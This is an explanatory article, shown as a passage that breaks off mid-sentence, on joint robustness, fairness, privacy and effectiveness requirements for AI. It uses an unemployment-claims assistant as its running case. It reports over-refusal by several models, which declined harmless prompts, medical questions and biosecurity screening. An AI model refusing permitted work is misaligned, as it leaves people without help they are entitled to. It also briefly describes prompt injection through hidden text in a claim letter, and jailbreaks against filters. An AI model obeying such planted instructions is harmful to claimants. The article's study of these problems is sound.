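# Robustness, fairness, privacy and effectiveness as joint requirements for AGI systems

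## What do robustness, fairness, privacy and effectiveness mean for a general-purpose AI system?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system needs robustness, fairness, privacy and effectiveness before hospitals, banks, offices and public services can rely on it. A robust system keeps its performance and behaviour acceptable when inputs or conditions change, by accident or by attack. A fair system does not treat people or groups differently without justification. Privacy means protecting people against improper collection, inference, use or disclosure of information about them. An effective system succeeds at the real task, with real users, in the setting where they use it. These properties apply to any AI, but they are hardest to define for general-purpose systems, which people can use for many tasks that the maker did not individually specify. Meeting one requirement can also make another harder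 to meet.

### An assistant for benefit claims

Robustness, fairness, privacy and effectiveness all matter at once in US unemployment insurance. A person who loses a job files a claim, the former employer is notified and may dispute it, and a civil servant called an adjudicator decides whether the claimant earned enough in the relevant period and left the job through no fault of their own. If the two accounts differ, the adjudicator sends questions to one or both sides, and the exchange can take weeks. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, built an assistant for this step with the US Department of Labor and Colorado's labour department. One language model takes in the claim file and proposes topics to follow up, such as an employer's accusation that the claimant slept on a night shift. The adjudicator picks among the topics and can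 add instructions. A second model then drafts the questions, which the adjudicator can edit or drop.

The team documented a weakness in the assistant's effectiveness. In a randomised trial on real past cases, quality-assurance staff assessed questions from the model alone, from adjudicators working with it and from adjudicators working unaided. The assistant did much better than the historical record, and adjudicators rated it highly. But it brought no gain in quality or speed over the unaided adjudicators, which implies that they too had done better than the historical record. An agency looking only at past performance and staff satisfaction would have had the usual grounds for adopting it. The assistant may have made adjudicators more consistent with one another, but Magesh and colleagues present this only as a possibility. The trial's results are a reason for caution about reports such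 as StateTech's *Ohio Uses Generative AI to Simplify Unemployment Policies, Improve Call Reviews* (2026), in which state officials credit generative AI with cutting the time that staff spend researching a 470-page policy manual. That claim appears to rest on a before-and-after comparison, which in Colorado made the assistant look more effective than the comparison with unaided adjudicators did.

A robust system keeps performing well in emergencies, on complex cases and under deliberate interference. The Colorado models use claims filed from January 2022 onward because the team wanted to avoid the unusual conditions of the pandemic. That choice makes sense for ordinary years, but it leaves out the kind of emergency in which agencies most need help. During the pandemic, the share of unemployment payments that arrived on time fell from 90% to 52%. Performance can also drop without an emergency.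 *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study with a large Canadian child-welfare agency, reports that language models could trace themes through a family's case but could not correctly identify which case notes were relevant to the family's goals, and that they did worse on complex cases. People can also interfere with a system deliberately through prompt injection, which means hiding an instruction in material that the system reads. For example, an employer could attach a letter containing text too faint for a person to notice, with an instruction to treat the dismissal as misconduct.

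Claim files record people's reasons for leaving work, including illness in the family. The Colorado team kept every record inside the agency's secure computing environment, chiefly to prevent leaks to the outside. But if a model trained on those files retained parts of them, it could repeat a detail of one claimant's illness in a question drafted for another. The secure environment would not prevent this, because questionnaires have to leave the agency. The privacy rule also barred the team from sending data to an outside company, so it used only open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, and gave up the strongest commercial ones.

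The most obvious way the system could become unfair is by learning from the same historical files. Scholars of mass adjudication, whom Magesh and colleagues cite, write of "benefits roulette", in which the outcome may depend more on who decides the case than on its facts. A model that imitates past questions also copies the habits that shaped them. If adjudicators used to press claimants with poor written English harder than others in the same circumstances, the model's drafts would too, and if the group were small, this would barely affect an average quality score.

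Human review is the usual safeguard against these problems, but it offers only partial protection. Nevada's employment agency planned to use a Google-run tool for appeals from the summer of 2024, but the tool was delayed because it was less accurate than the agency wanted, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. A person verifies the output. But if the referee who hears the appeal adopts a fact that the model invented, a court may be unable to overturn the decision, Gizmodo reported, and officials could find it hard to trace the source of the error. Errors in this field also multiply quickly. A model that Michigan introduced in 2013 to detect fraudulent claims led to false accusations against more than 20,000 people, some of whom faced fines as high as $100,000.

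### Language models, training and agents

Most of these failures have their origin in how developers make language models. A large language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. Given a stretch of text, it computes how probable each possible next token is, a token being a word or a piece of one. The probability of a whole text is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

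P(x₁, …, x_N) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(x_N | x₁, …, x_{N−1})

In the first stage of training, developers collect text from books, articles, websites and forums, and adjust the model's parameters to make the probability it assigns to that text as high as they can. To write, the model produces one token, appends it to the text and computes the next. Generative models include language models and models that produce images or other content.

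After this stage, a model can continue text but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers add another stage called post-training. *A Survey on Responsible Generative AI* (Gu, 2024) describes the classic method. People write good answers to sample prompts, and the model learns to reproduce them. People then rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving far from its behaviour at the start of this step. The reward model only approximates human judgement, and language models can learn to exploit its errors. The Colorado team's own training, on claim details paired with follow-up questions, is part of post-training.

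Neither stage separates general knowledge from particular records. The parameters can hold enough of a single document for someone to recover it. This is called memorisation, and researchers have extracted training text from language models because of it. Both stages also make the model depend on its training data. When claims in use differ from claims in training, because a statute has changed or a recession has brought in new kinds of worker, the difference is called distribution shift, and it makes past test results a weaker guide.

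The Colorado assistant only drafts text, so the adjudicator can strike out its mistakes. A model becomes an agent when it is connected to a wage database, a mailbox and a case-management system and can act through them over several steps. Its mistakes can then go straight to the claimant or into the file.

### The fourfold goal and AGI

Gu also names the four goals together in a section on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defines broadly as machines that can perform any intellectual task a human can. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), written for Google DeepMind, sets a lower bar of being at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Researchers dispute whether present systems qualify. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that they do, while the AGI pioneer Joscha Bach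 told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), that a truly intelligent system would not need to devour the entire internet. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that there is no generally accepted test to settle the matter. A claims office faces the same four requirements whether or not its system counts as AGI.

Four of the survey's obstacles to AGI correspond closely to the four goals. Generative models hallucinate, meaning they produce false or invented content, which leads to wrong decisions. They also inherit biases from their training data, and the sources of these biases are hard to identify and remove. Attackers can mislead the parts of a system that perceive images or other input. A model trained on sensitive data may leak it through its output. Gu concludes that developers must address such limitations to ensure the robustness, fairness,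 privacy and effectiveness of AGI systems in real use.

The same section describes two strategies for building towards AGI. Under the coordination strategy, a language model acts as a controller that splits a task into subtasks, hands each to another model and assembles the results. For an illustrated history of the German flag, it would use three different models to generate the text, pictures and video. The unified strategy puts all these abilities into a single model. If a claims office uses coordination, an inspector can test the document reader separately from the question writer, but an attacker gains a new target in the way the controller divides the work, a danger that Gu notes. A unified model removes that target because it has no separate components, but this also means the inspector can't test them individually.

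That section gives each obstacle only a sentence or two, and lists the four goals without defining them or analysing how they conflict. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (2025), a survey of agents that carry out data analysis, similarly separates task effectiveness from trustworthiness, which it uses as a heading for fairness, privacy and robustness. It goes a little further by noting trade-offs, such as the one between privacy and accuracy, and calling for evaluation against several objectives at once.

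### Two ways of dividing trustworthiness

Frameworks for trustworthy AI define these terms more carefully. The best-known American one comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. The framework's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics: validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; transparency and accountability; explainable workings and interpretable output; privacy protection; and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. Effectiveness and everyday robustness fall under validity and reliability, which NIST treats as the base for the others. Resistance to attack falls mostly under security.

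*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that revise themselves, combines NIST's list with several others into eight groups. Like NIST, it places robustness with validity, puts attacks under security, and treats privacy and fairness separately. It differs mainly in having one group for value alignment and behavioural safety, and another for human control, meaning that people can inspect, interrupt and correct the system. TrustLLM, one of the lists it draws on, has eight dimensions, but none covers whether the system does its job. The closest is truthfulness, but an assistant can be truthful and still be useless to an adjudicator.

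NIST acknowledges more openly than most that these properties can conflict. Accuracy can conflict with robustness, and where data are sparse, a technique that protects privacy may reduce accuracy and so affect fairness. For example, if a claims office has few claimants from a small community, blurring their records enough to protect them may leave the model with too little information to serve them well. NIST offers no formula for such cases and says the answer depends on the values relevant in each context. But it considers a system only as trustworthy as its weakest characteristic, so strength in one property can't make up for weakness in another, and a highly secure system that treats people unfairly is still undesirable.

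Under both frameworks, numerical measures alone do not establish fairness. Pu and colleagues hold that neither high overall accuracy nor numerical equality between groups is enough, and NIST gives the example of a system whose predictions are balanced across demographic groups but which people with disabilities cannot use. NIST's wording may change, because the agency is revising its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, among other subjects.

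### What generality changes

NIST, following an international standard, defines validation as confirmation, by objective evidence, that a product meets the requirements for "a specific intended use or application". Unlike a fraud detector, which has one such use, a general-purpose model has none, or thousands, so requirements for its robustness, fairness, privacy and effectiveness are harder to state.

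Robustness is harder to test in a general-purpose AI system because nobody can list the possible inputs. A conventional eligibility program accepts a form with fixed fields, so testers can at least describe the range of inputs. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that with a language model, the set of things one could ask it to do becomes open-ended. Any test is therefore a sample from a population whose limits are unknown. NIST nonetheless counts uses that no one initially anticipated as part of robustness, and expects the system to keep harm low in those uses too.

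Fairness testing usually begins with a list of groups to compare. An unemployment office that uses a model to sort claims can draw up this list from the law and its own records. The developer of a general-purpose model does not know whether it will be used to sort claims, mark essays or screen tenants, and so cannot know whom its errors will affect. If a group is left off the list, the tests will not measure how the model treats it.

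Personal data can enter a general-purpose system in several ways. Protecting the training set does not protect a medical letter that a claimant uploads later or a wage record that an agent fetches during a task. The system may also infer a pregnancy or a disability that nobody disclosed. Pu and colleagues therefore say that privacy protects against improper inference and use as well as collection and disclosure, and they note that even authorised processing can pose risks.

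No single measure captures the effectiveness of a general-purpose system. The Century Foundation, an American think tank, suggests that a well-designed claims assistant might produce a timeline of events, flag conflicting information, cite the relevant law and link to the documents. Each of these four tasks can go wrong in its own way, and success at one is little evidence of success at another. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a study of access to food assistance, cites a randomised trial in which chatbots helped caseworkers answer factual questions, provided that the chatbots were accurate. The Colorado assistant, which helped with the less clear-cut task of deciding what to ask, brought no such benefit.

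### Certifying a model or certifying a system

An assessor can examine either the model or the system. The model is the trained set of parameters. The system also includes the instructions, tools, data connections and filters around it, and arguably the people who act on its output. Test scores can depend heavily on the rest of the system as well as the model. ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two different pieces of connecting software. AGI Society reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next.

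There is still a case for assessing models. One model may underlie thousands of systems, all of which inherit its memorised records and learned biases. The developer can also inspect training data that an unemployment office will never see, and it would be wasteful for each office to repeat the same tests. But a model on its own has no claimants, adjudicators or existing procedure to improve on, so it cannot be effective or ineffective in the sense that matters here. Its fairness can be only partly assessed, because the decision and the people it affects depend on how the model is used. The Colorado trial could reach its uncomfortable finding because it compared staff who had the assistant with staff who did not.

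System certification achieves this relevance by narrowing its scope. A certificate covers a stated use under stated conditions, including the tasks, users, inputs and surroundings, so a new model or a new kind of claim requires a new assessment. This may not satisfy someone who wants to know whether a system is reliable in general. *Improving AGI Evaluation* (Hawkins, 2025) offers something of a middle way. Hawkins argues that the field has relied on synthetic puzzles built from intuitions about intelligence, and that these have served it badly because systems learn to game them and researchers then decide that the task did not need intelligence after all. Hawkins would judge a candidate AGI by how robustly it does real work, using methods by which data scientists in banks and insurers check a model before they depend on it.

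The first method is out-of-time testing, in which all the training data predate the test. For example, a system given only the earlier literature could be asked to produce something equivalent to the paper that introduced Bitcoin. The second method withholds a whole group of data from training, for example by asking for a textbook on a subject the system has never seen covered in that language. The third tests how the system handles uncertainty, in a setting similar to the claims office example. Hawkins proposes a simulator in which the system processes documents according to a job manual, some of whose rules conflict in a small share of cases. A good system asks for more information or refers the case to a manager. In the easy version, the instructions list the rules that may conflict and the possible responses. In the hard version, the system is told only to process the inbox according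 to the manual and has to find the conflict itself.

Hawkins reports no results from this proposal. The out-of-time test would be expensive at the scale of current models because it requires training one from scratch on old text alone. A claims office could apply the idea more cheaply by training on claims up to a certain date and testing on later ones, provided that the underlying model had not seen the later ones either. More importantly, the three tests address robustness and effectiveness but almost ignore fairness and privacy. Testing on a new group shows whether the system's skill carries over to that group, but not whether it treats the group's members justly. Hawkins treats memorisation mainly as something that spoils a test, and mentions it only in passing as a security risk. An assistant could pass all three tests and still question some claimants more harshly than others, or reveal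 a stranger's diagnosis.

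## Does making a system more robust make it less useful?

With current methods, making a system more robust usually makes it less useful. Image classifiers that resist deliberate tampering make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. Language models with stronger safeguards refuse some harmless requests, use more computing power or reason less well. Researchers disagree about how much of this trade-off is unavoidable. The debate started with images, where it is easiest to state exactly what an attacker may change.

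### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters to keep its average loss low, the loss being a measure of how wrong the model is on one example. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, instead minimised the worst loss that an attacker could cause within a permitted change to the input:

min_θ E [ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

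In this formula, x is an image, y is its correct label, θ is the set of model parameters, L is the loss and E is the average over all images. The attacker adds a change δ to the image, chosen from a permitted set S to maximise the loss, and the defender chooses θ to minimise the average of that maximum loss. Typically S allows every pixel to move by up to eight levels of brightness on a scale of 0 to 255, which people barely notice.

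Adversarial training alternates between altering the training data to raise the network's loss and adjusting the network to lower it. In one round on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the procedure adds a little random noise to each photograph in a batch. For every pixel, it then calculates whether a brighter or a darker value would increase the loss, and moves the pixel two levels in that direction. If a pixel is now more than eight levels from its original value, the procedure moves it back to that limit. After seven such steps, the alterations are close to the most damaging that this kind of attacker could make against the current network. The procedure then adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss on the altered photographs, keeping their original labels. The next round needs new alterations because the old ones were calculated for the previous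 parameters.

With ordinary training, the CIFAR-10 network classified 95.2% of new photographs correctly. After adversarial training, it classified 87.3% of unaltered photographs correctly, a drop of about eight percentage points, and 45.8% under the strongest attack that Mądry and colleagues tried on it. The gain in robustness was substantial, since accuracy under attack can collapse without such training. One network trained without it classified 99.2% of handwritten digits correctly, but only 6.4% under a much simpler attack. Size also mattered, as some small networks learned nothing from adversarial training and gave the same answer for every image.

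The 45.8% is only an upper limit on the network's real robustness. Accuracy was 50.0% under a seven-step attack and lower under a twenty-step one, so a stronger attack might reduce it further. Some other defences, such as randomised smoothing, come with a proof that no permitted change to the input can alter the answer.

### A task in which accuracy and robustness conflict

Better training may not recover the lost eight points. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task in which it can't recover the lost accuracy, however much data the developer has. Each example belongs to one of two classes, +1 or −1. One feature matches the class 95% of the time. The example also has many weak features, each a random number whose average is slightly above zero in one class and slightly below zero in the other.

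Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with an average of 0.03 in one class and −0.03 in the other, and a standard deviation of 1. Each feature alone points to the right class only about 51% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 cancels out most of the random variation, so the average has the right sign more than 99% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features and mostly ignore the reliable one.

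An attacker who can move every feature by 0.06 hardly affects the reliable feature, whose value is +1 or −1. But the same change shifts the weak features from an average of 0.03 to −0.03, so they look exactly as if they came from the other class. A classifier that uses only their average drops from over 99% accuracy to under 1%.

Tsipras and colleagues proved a limit that applies to every possible classifier for this task. If the reliable feature is right with probability p, and the classifier's ordinary error rate is at most e, then

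accuracy under attack ≤ e × p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the multiplier is 19, so a classifier with 99% accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack. In 100 examples, the reliable feature is wrong in five. A classifier that makes only one mistake must therefore follow the weak features in at least four of those five. Under attack, the reliable feature is still right in 95 examples, but the weak features now contradict it. In the other five, all the features point to the wrong answer. The classifier can't distinguish the 95 disagreements from the earlier ones, so it again follows the weak features at least four-fifths of the time, which leaves at most 19 correct answers.

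Giving up some ordinary accuracy for robustness can be a very good trade. A classifier with 96% ordinary accuracy could score at most 76% under attack, while one that used only the reliable feature would score 95% in both conditions. Lowering ordinary accuracy from 99% to 95% would raise accuracy under attack from at most 19% to 95%.

But Tsipras and colleagues also found that when they had few training images, adversarial training sometimes improved ordinary accuracy, particularly on handwritten digits, because the altered images worked as extra data. As they added real images, the advantage shrank and eventually became a loss.

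### Does real data look like this?

The proof shows that a conflict can exist, but not how often real tasks have this structure. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measures how far apart the classes are in four image collections. On CIFAR-10, with brightness on a scale of 0 to 1, the usual attack can change each pixel by up to 0.031. The two most similar training images from different classes differ by 0.212 at the pixel where they differ most. In all four collections, the gap was at least about three times the usual attack size, once the team had set aside a handful of duplicates and very noisy images.

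If images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, a simple rule is both accurate and robust. The rule assigns any new image to the class of its nearest neighbour among all possible images. If an attacker changes a picture of a cat by less than r, the result is still less than r from the original and more than r from every dog, so the rule still gives the right answer. The task that Tsipras and colleagues built lacks this separation between classes, because its random features overlap and some examples of one class look just like examples of the other.

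Yang and colleagues concluded that the loss of accuracy on images comes from training methods. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.8% of its training images correctly but only 83.5% of new ones, and under attack the gap was about 50 points. The network had learned to resist attacks on the images it knew, but little of this resistance carried over to new ones. The team then added dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. On photographs of house numbers, this raised one robust network's ordinary accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. Because both rose, the original network cannot have been at the limit of what was possible.

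The rule in this proof is far from a working classifier because it requires every possible image of a cat, while a developer has only a sample. The proof also assumes that an altered image keeps its original label. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites experiments in which larger models and more data made CIFAR-10 classifiers more robust. The gains levelled off near 90% accuracy, partly because some of the altered images fooled people too, which leaves their correct labels unclear.

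The two results are compatible because they describe different data. A classifier can be both accurate and robust on well-separated photographs. This may not be possible with claim files, since two accounts of a dismissal can be almost identical and still deserve different decisions. A developer has to examine the data for a particular task to find out whether robustness must reduce accuracy.

Robust image classifiers are still less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images, but the gap has shrunk. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust classifiers with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model had 93.6% accuracy on unaltered images and 75.3% under attack, a large improvement on the network of 2017, but the best ordinary model reaches 99.5% on unaltered images. On ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection, the most robust model scored 78.8% on unaltered images,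 against 91.0% for the best ordinary one, and 62.1% under attack, even though the attacker could change each pixel only half as much. Part of the gap arises because robust models often use older designs. Among models of the same or similar design, the average gap was between 3.5 and 17.5 points, depending on the images and the attack. About half of these matches were only approximate, and the newest robust model dated from 2024.

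### Language models that refuse too much

The formula for images does not transfer easily to language models, because attackers are not limited to small changes. They can reword a whole request, spread it over a long conversation or use prompt injection. A request worded to get round a model's safeguards is called a jailbreak. Developers respond by training models to refuse harmful requests and by adding filters, but both can also block harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal. In one case, Meta's Llama-3-8B refused to help a user with a website for debatable content with a focus on free speech.

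That example comes from *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), which measured both kinds of mistake in 21 open-weight models. Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of harmless prompts in one test set and gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of harmful ones. DeepSeek-R1-7B showed the opposite pattern, with rates of 0.3% and 29.7%. Across all 21 models, however, there was almost no correlation between the two rates (r = −0.03). Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both, with 0.8% and 0.2%, while Airavata, a model for Indian languages, did badly on both, with 40.7% and 11.7%. The unsafe rates are less certain than the refusal rates because the two models used to judge the answers often differed on which ones were unsafe.

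Despite this lack of correlation, making a model more cautious can still make it less useful. Models differ in how well they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and those differences can hide a trade-off within each model. *OPIUM* (2026) shows this by changing one model at a time. The researchers strengthened refusal in a Qwen model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal calculations. The share of harmful requests that it answered fell from 32.5% to 14.1%, but the share of harmless prompts that it answered in full also fell, from 56.3% to 38.4%. The paper's own method raised that second share to 61.3% but lost most of the safety gain, since the model then answered 27.5% of the harmful requests.

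Older tests of over-refusal have become too easy to be very informative. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that six models scored close to perfect on the classic ones. *SSP-Bench* (2026) is meant to avoid this problem by using freshly generated prompts alongside a fixed set. Claude 3.5, an older Anthropic model, refused about 32% of harmless prompts in both versions, while models in the newer Qwen 3.5 family answered between 78% and 84%. However, GPT-4o fell from third to ninth place when the prompts changed, and Grok 4 rose from sixth to third. Over-refusal is therefore subject to distribution shift, and a buyer who relied on the fixed set could pick the wrong model.

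### Setting the threshold of a filter

Filters make the trade-off easier to see because it comes down to one number. A filter is a separate program, often a smaller language model, that gives each request or answer a score for how likely it is to be harmful. The operator chooses a threshold, and the filter blocks everything that scores above it. Suppose that 100,000 harmless requests and 100 attacks arrive. The results might look like this:

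| Threshold | Attacks missed | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocked requests that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 50 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 400 | 19% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 2,000 | 5% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 stops 15 more attacks and blocks 350 more harmless requests, or about 23 for each attack. Lowering it again to 0.2 stops only four more attacks and blocks 400 more harmless requests for each one. That may be reasonable for keeping someone from making a chemical weapon, but it would be absurd for preventing a rude poem. In a claims office, one of those 400 requests might contain a claimant's account of an assault at work. Because attacks are so rare, even a threshold of 0.5 blocks four harmless requests for every attack.

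An operator can only choose a row in this table. To improve every row, developers need a filter that better distinguishes the two kinds of request. One of the best-documented attempts is Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The researchers described in ordinary language which content to allow and which to block, had a language model generate examples of both, and trained filters on them. One filter checked what users sent, and another scored the model's answer as it was being written and could stop it partway through. In an automated test on dangerous chemistry, the share of successful jailbreaks fell from 86% to 4.4%.

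*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's summary of its own work, reports that the filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The increase amounts to about 19 conversations, so the sample was too small to measure it precisely. An earlier prototype resisted thousands of hours of attacks but refused too many harmless questions to be practical.

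*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage design that reduces the computing needed for filtering. The first check, which takes very little computing, examines the model's internal calculations during every conversation and passes anything suspicious, about 5.5% of traffic, to a stronger filter. This check can use a low threshold because its false alarms use some extra computing but do not lead directly to a refusal. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* puts the extra computing at about 1%.

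The reduction in computing is large and convincing, but the improvement in refusals is harder to judge. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from the 2025 system's 0.38% to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues measured their own version of the earlier design on real traffic, it refused only 0.073%, which makes the drop closer to a third. A two-stage version without the internal check refused even less, 0.036%, but needed about eight times as much computing. The new system also appears to be the most robust of those tested, with one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts against five in 569,000 for the version without the internal check, but these counts are too small to separate the two.

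An average over all traffic is also a poor measure of how a filter affects people whose work resembles what it looks for. Cunningham and colleagues found that the internal check, used alone, flagged more harmless scientific requests. Recent tests of Anthropic's models show how concentrated refusals can be. In *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models can simulate environments in text, Claude Fable 5 refused 80% of the items and Claude Opus 5 refused 64%, nearly always because of restrictions on cybersecurity content. The later Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 41%. The newer models scored about the same as the older ones on the items they answered, so the change was mostly in how often they refused.

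In a similar case from medicine, *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) compared four models on eight sets of questions. Wherever Fable 5 refused a noticeable share, it had the lowest raw accuracy but the highest accuracy counting only the questions that each model answered. The second comparison may overstate its accuracy, because the questions it refused could have been harder. But on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, all three other models correctly answered 215 of the 258 questions that Fable 5 missed. These refusals would make the system less effective for a hospital, even if it could have answered the questions correctly.

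Refusal can interfere with safety work. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a test in which models had to screen biological sequences for danger, using harmless and toxin-like stand-ins. Claude Opus 4.8 refused to examine 71 of the 100 toxin-like sequences and 18 of the 100 harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 57 and 37, respectively. By refusing, both models left more of the dangerous-looking sequences unscreened than the harmless ones.

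### The safety tax on reasoning

Safety training can also make a model worse at tasks unrelated to harmful requests. The effect is clearest in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one such model, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 examples of refusals to harmful questions. The examples contained long reasoning before the refusal in one version, and a short fixed thought followed by an immediate refusal in the other. They then tested the model on mathematics and science problems and on 1,000 harmful questions.

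| Model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After added training on long refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After added training on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |

The short refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers, but they left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before its reasoning training. The long refusals lowered its reasoning score by only seven points but reduced harmful answers much less. The effects of the long refusals also varied between models. A DeepSeek model lost one point on the science questions, while LIMO-32B lost eight and gave slightly more harmful answers than before.

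Some of the gain in safety may be over-refusal. Huang and colleagues use a request for a Spanish swear word as an example of a harmful question, though many people would consider it harmless. Part of the loss in reasoning may come from the training examples, because their short, fixed thoughts teach a model not to reason.

Later work suggests that much of this loss is avoidable. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as the drop in a model's reasoning performance after safety training. Its method aims to prevent any drop by choosing training examples of moderate difficulty and rewarding the model for results that a program can check. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews other methods, including freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning.

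A simpler remedy is to change less of the model. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) keeps the original parameters fixed and trains only a small correction to them. This made models about as safe as full retraining did, and their reasoning in mathematics, science and programming stayed close to its original level. Even the smallest possible correction of this type was enough, which implies that a model needs only a minor change to learn to refuse harmful requests, and that full retraining disturbs much else. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) is more cautious, reporting that earlier methods reduced the loss of reasoning ability but still left a slight one.

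## What does protecting training data cost in accuracy?

Training a language model to reveal almost nothing about any single record makes it less accurate, especially about facts that appear only a few times in its training data. The strictest method, differential privacy, puts a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the result of training. Researchers can now measure the resulting loss of accuracy because Google has trained a language model this way from start to finish, and others have checked how often such models state falsehoods. Less strict methods preserve more accuracy but don't guarantee such a limit.

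### A limit on what one record can change

Suppose that an agency trains a model on all its claim files, and then trains another in the same way on all but one of them. Training involves random choices, so either run could end in many different models, some more probable than others. If leaving out the file hardly changes these probabilities, nobody who examines the finished model can learn much about the file. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, state this condition formally. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets d and d′ that differ by one record, and for any set S of possible results,

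Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller privacy budget, ε, gives stronger protection. A second parameter, δ, allows for a small probability that the limit set by ε fails, and δ should be less than one divided by the number of records.

Because ε is an exponent, a privacy budget that looks modest can guarantee very little protection. At ε = 2, the factor e^ε is about 7.4. If a model trained without a claimant's file would output that person's illness with probability 1 in 1,000, training on the file could raise this to at most about 7.4 in 1,000. The factor is about 3,000 at ε = 8 and about nine million at ε = 16, so at either value the formula no longer rules out a model that outputs the illness every time.

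Differential privacy guarantees are upper limits on leakage, and real leakage may be much smaller. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) note that ε = 1,000 gives no meaningful formal protection against membership inference, which means working out whether a record was in the training data. Yet they cite experiments in which differential privacy with even larger values of ε stopped attackers from reconstructing the records themselves.

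### Clipping and noise

Ordinary training calculates a gradient for each example. The gradient is a list of numbers showing how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. Training averages the gradients over a batch and moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. An unusual example can have a very large gradient and so leave a recognisable trace in the model.

The private version by Abadi and colleagues draws each batch at random and keeps the gradients of its examples separate at first. It then clips them, which means shrinking any gradient gᵢ that is longer than a limit C down to length C:

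gᵢ ← gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖ / C)

With C = 1, the procedure divides a gradient of length 5 by five and leaves one of length 0.4 unchanged. No example can then change the sum of the clipped gradients by more than C. The procedure adds random noise with a standard deviation of σ × C to every entry of that sum, where σ is called the noise multiplier. It then divides by the batch size and uses the result to update the parameters.

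Every such step reveals a little more about the data, so the developer has to calculate the total budget over all of training. Random batches help, because any given record is missing from most of them. For a given ε, the noise must grow in proportion to the share of the data in each batch and to the square root of the number of steps. Much of the 2016 paper's contribution was a tighter calculation of the budget. For 10,000 steps with 1% of the data in each batch, σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001, it proved a budget of ε = 1.26, compared with 9.34 under the best earlier method. That lowered the factor e^ε from about 11,000 to 3.5 without changing the training.

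The noise interferes most with learning things that appear in only a few training examples. With a clipping limit of C = 1 and a noise multiplier of σ = 1, the noise typically shifts a batch's summed gradient by about 1 in any given direction. If 1,000 examples in the batch share a grammatical pattern, together they can shift the sum by up to 1,000, so the noise hardly matters. A fact that appears in only one example can shift the sum by at most 1, which the noise easily hides.

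### Why models need rare examples

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) argues that preventing a model from memorising individual training examples can cause more than a small loss of accuracy, because real data contain many rare cases that together make up a large share of the whole. A collection of bird photographs, for instance, may contain only one picture of some species. Memorising that picture helps the model recognise later ones if the species turns up occasionally, but achieves nothing if the picture is a one-off. No learning procedure can tell from one example whether it will be useful, so the most accurate strategy is to memorise all such pictures.

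Feldman measures memorisation by training with and without an example and comparing how often the model then gives that example its recorded label:

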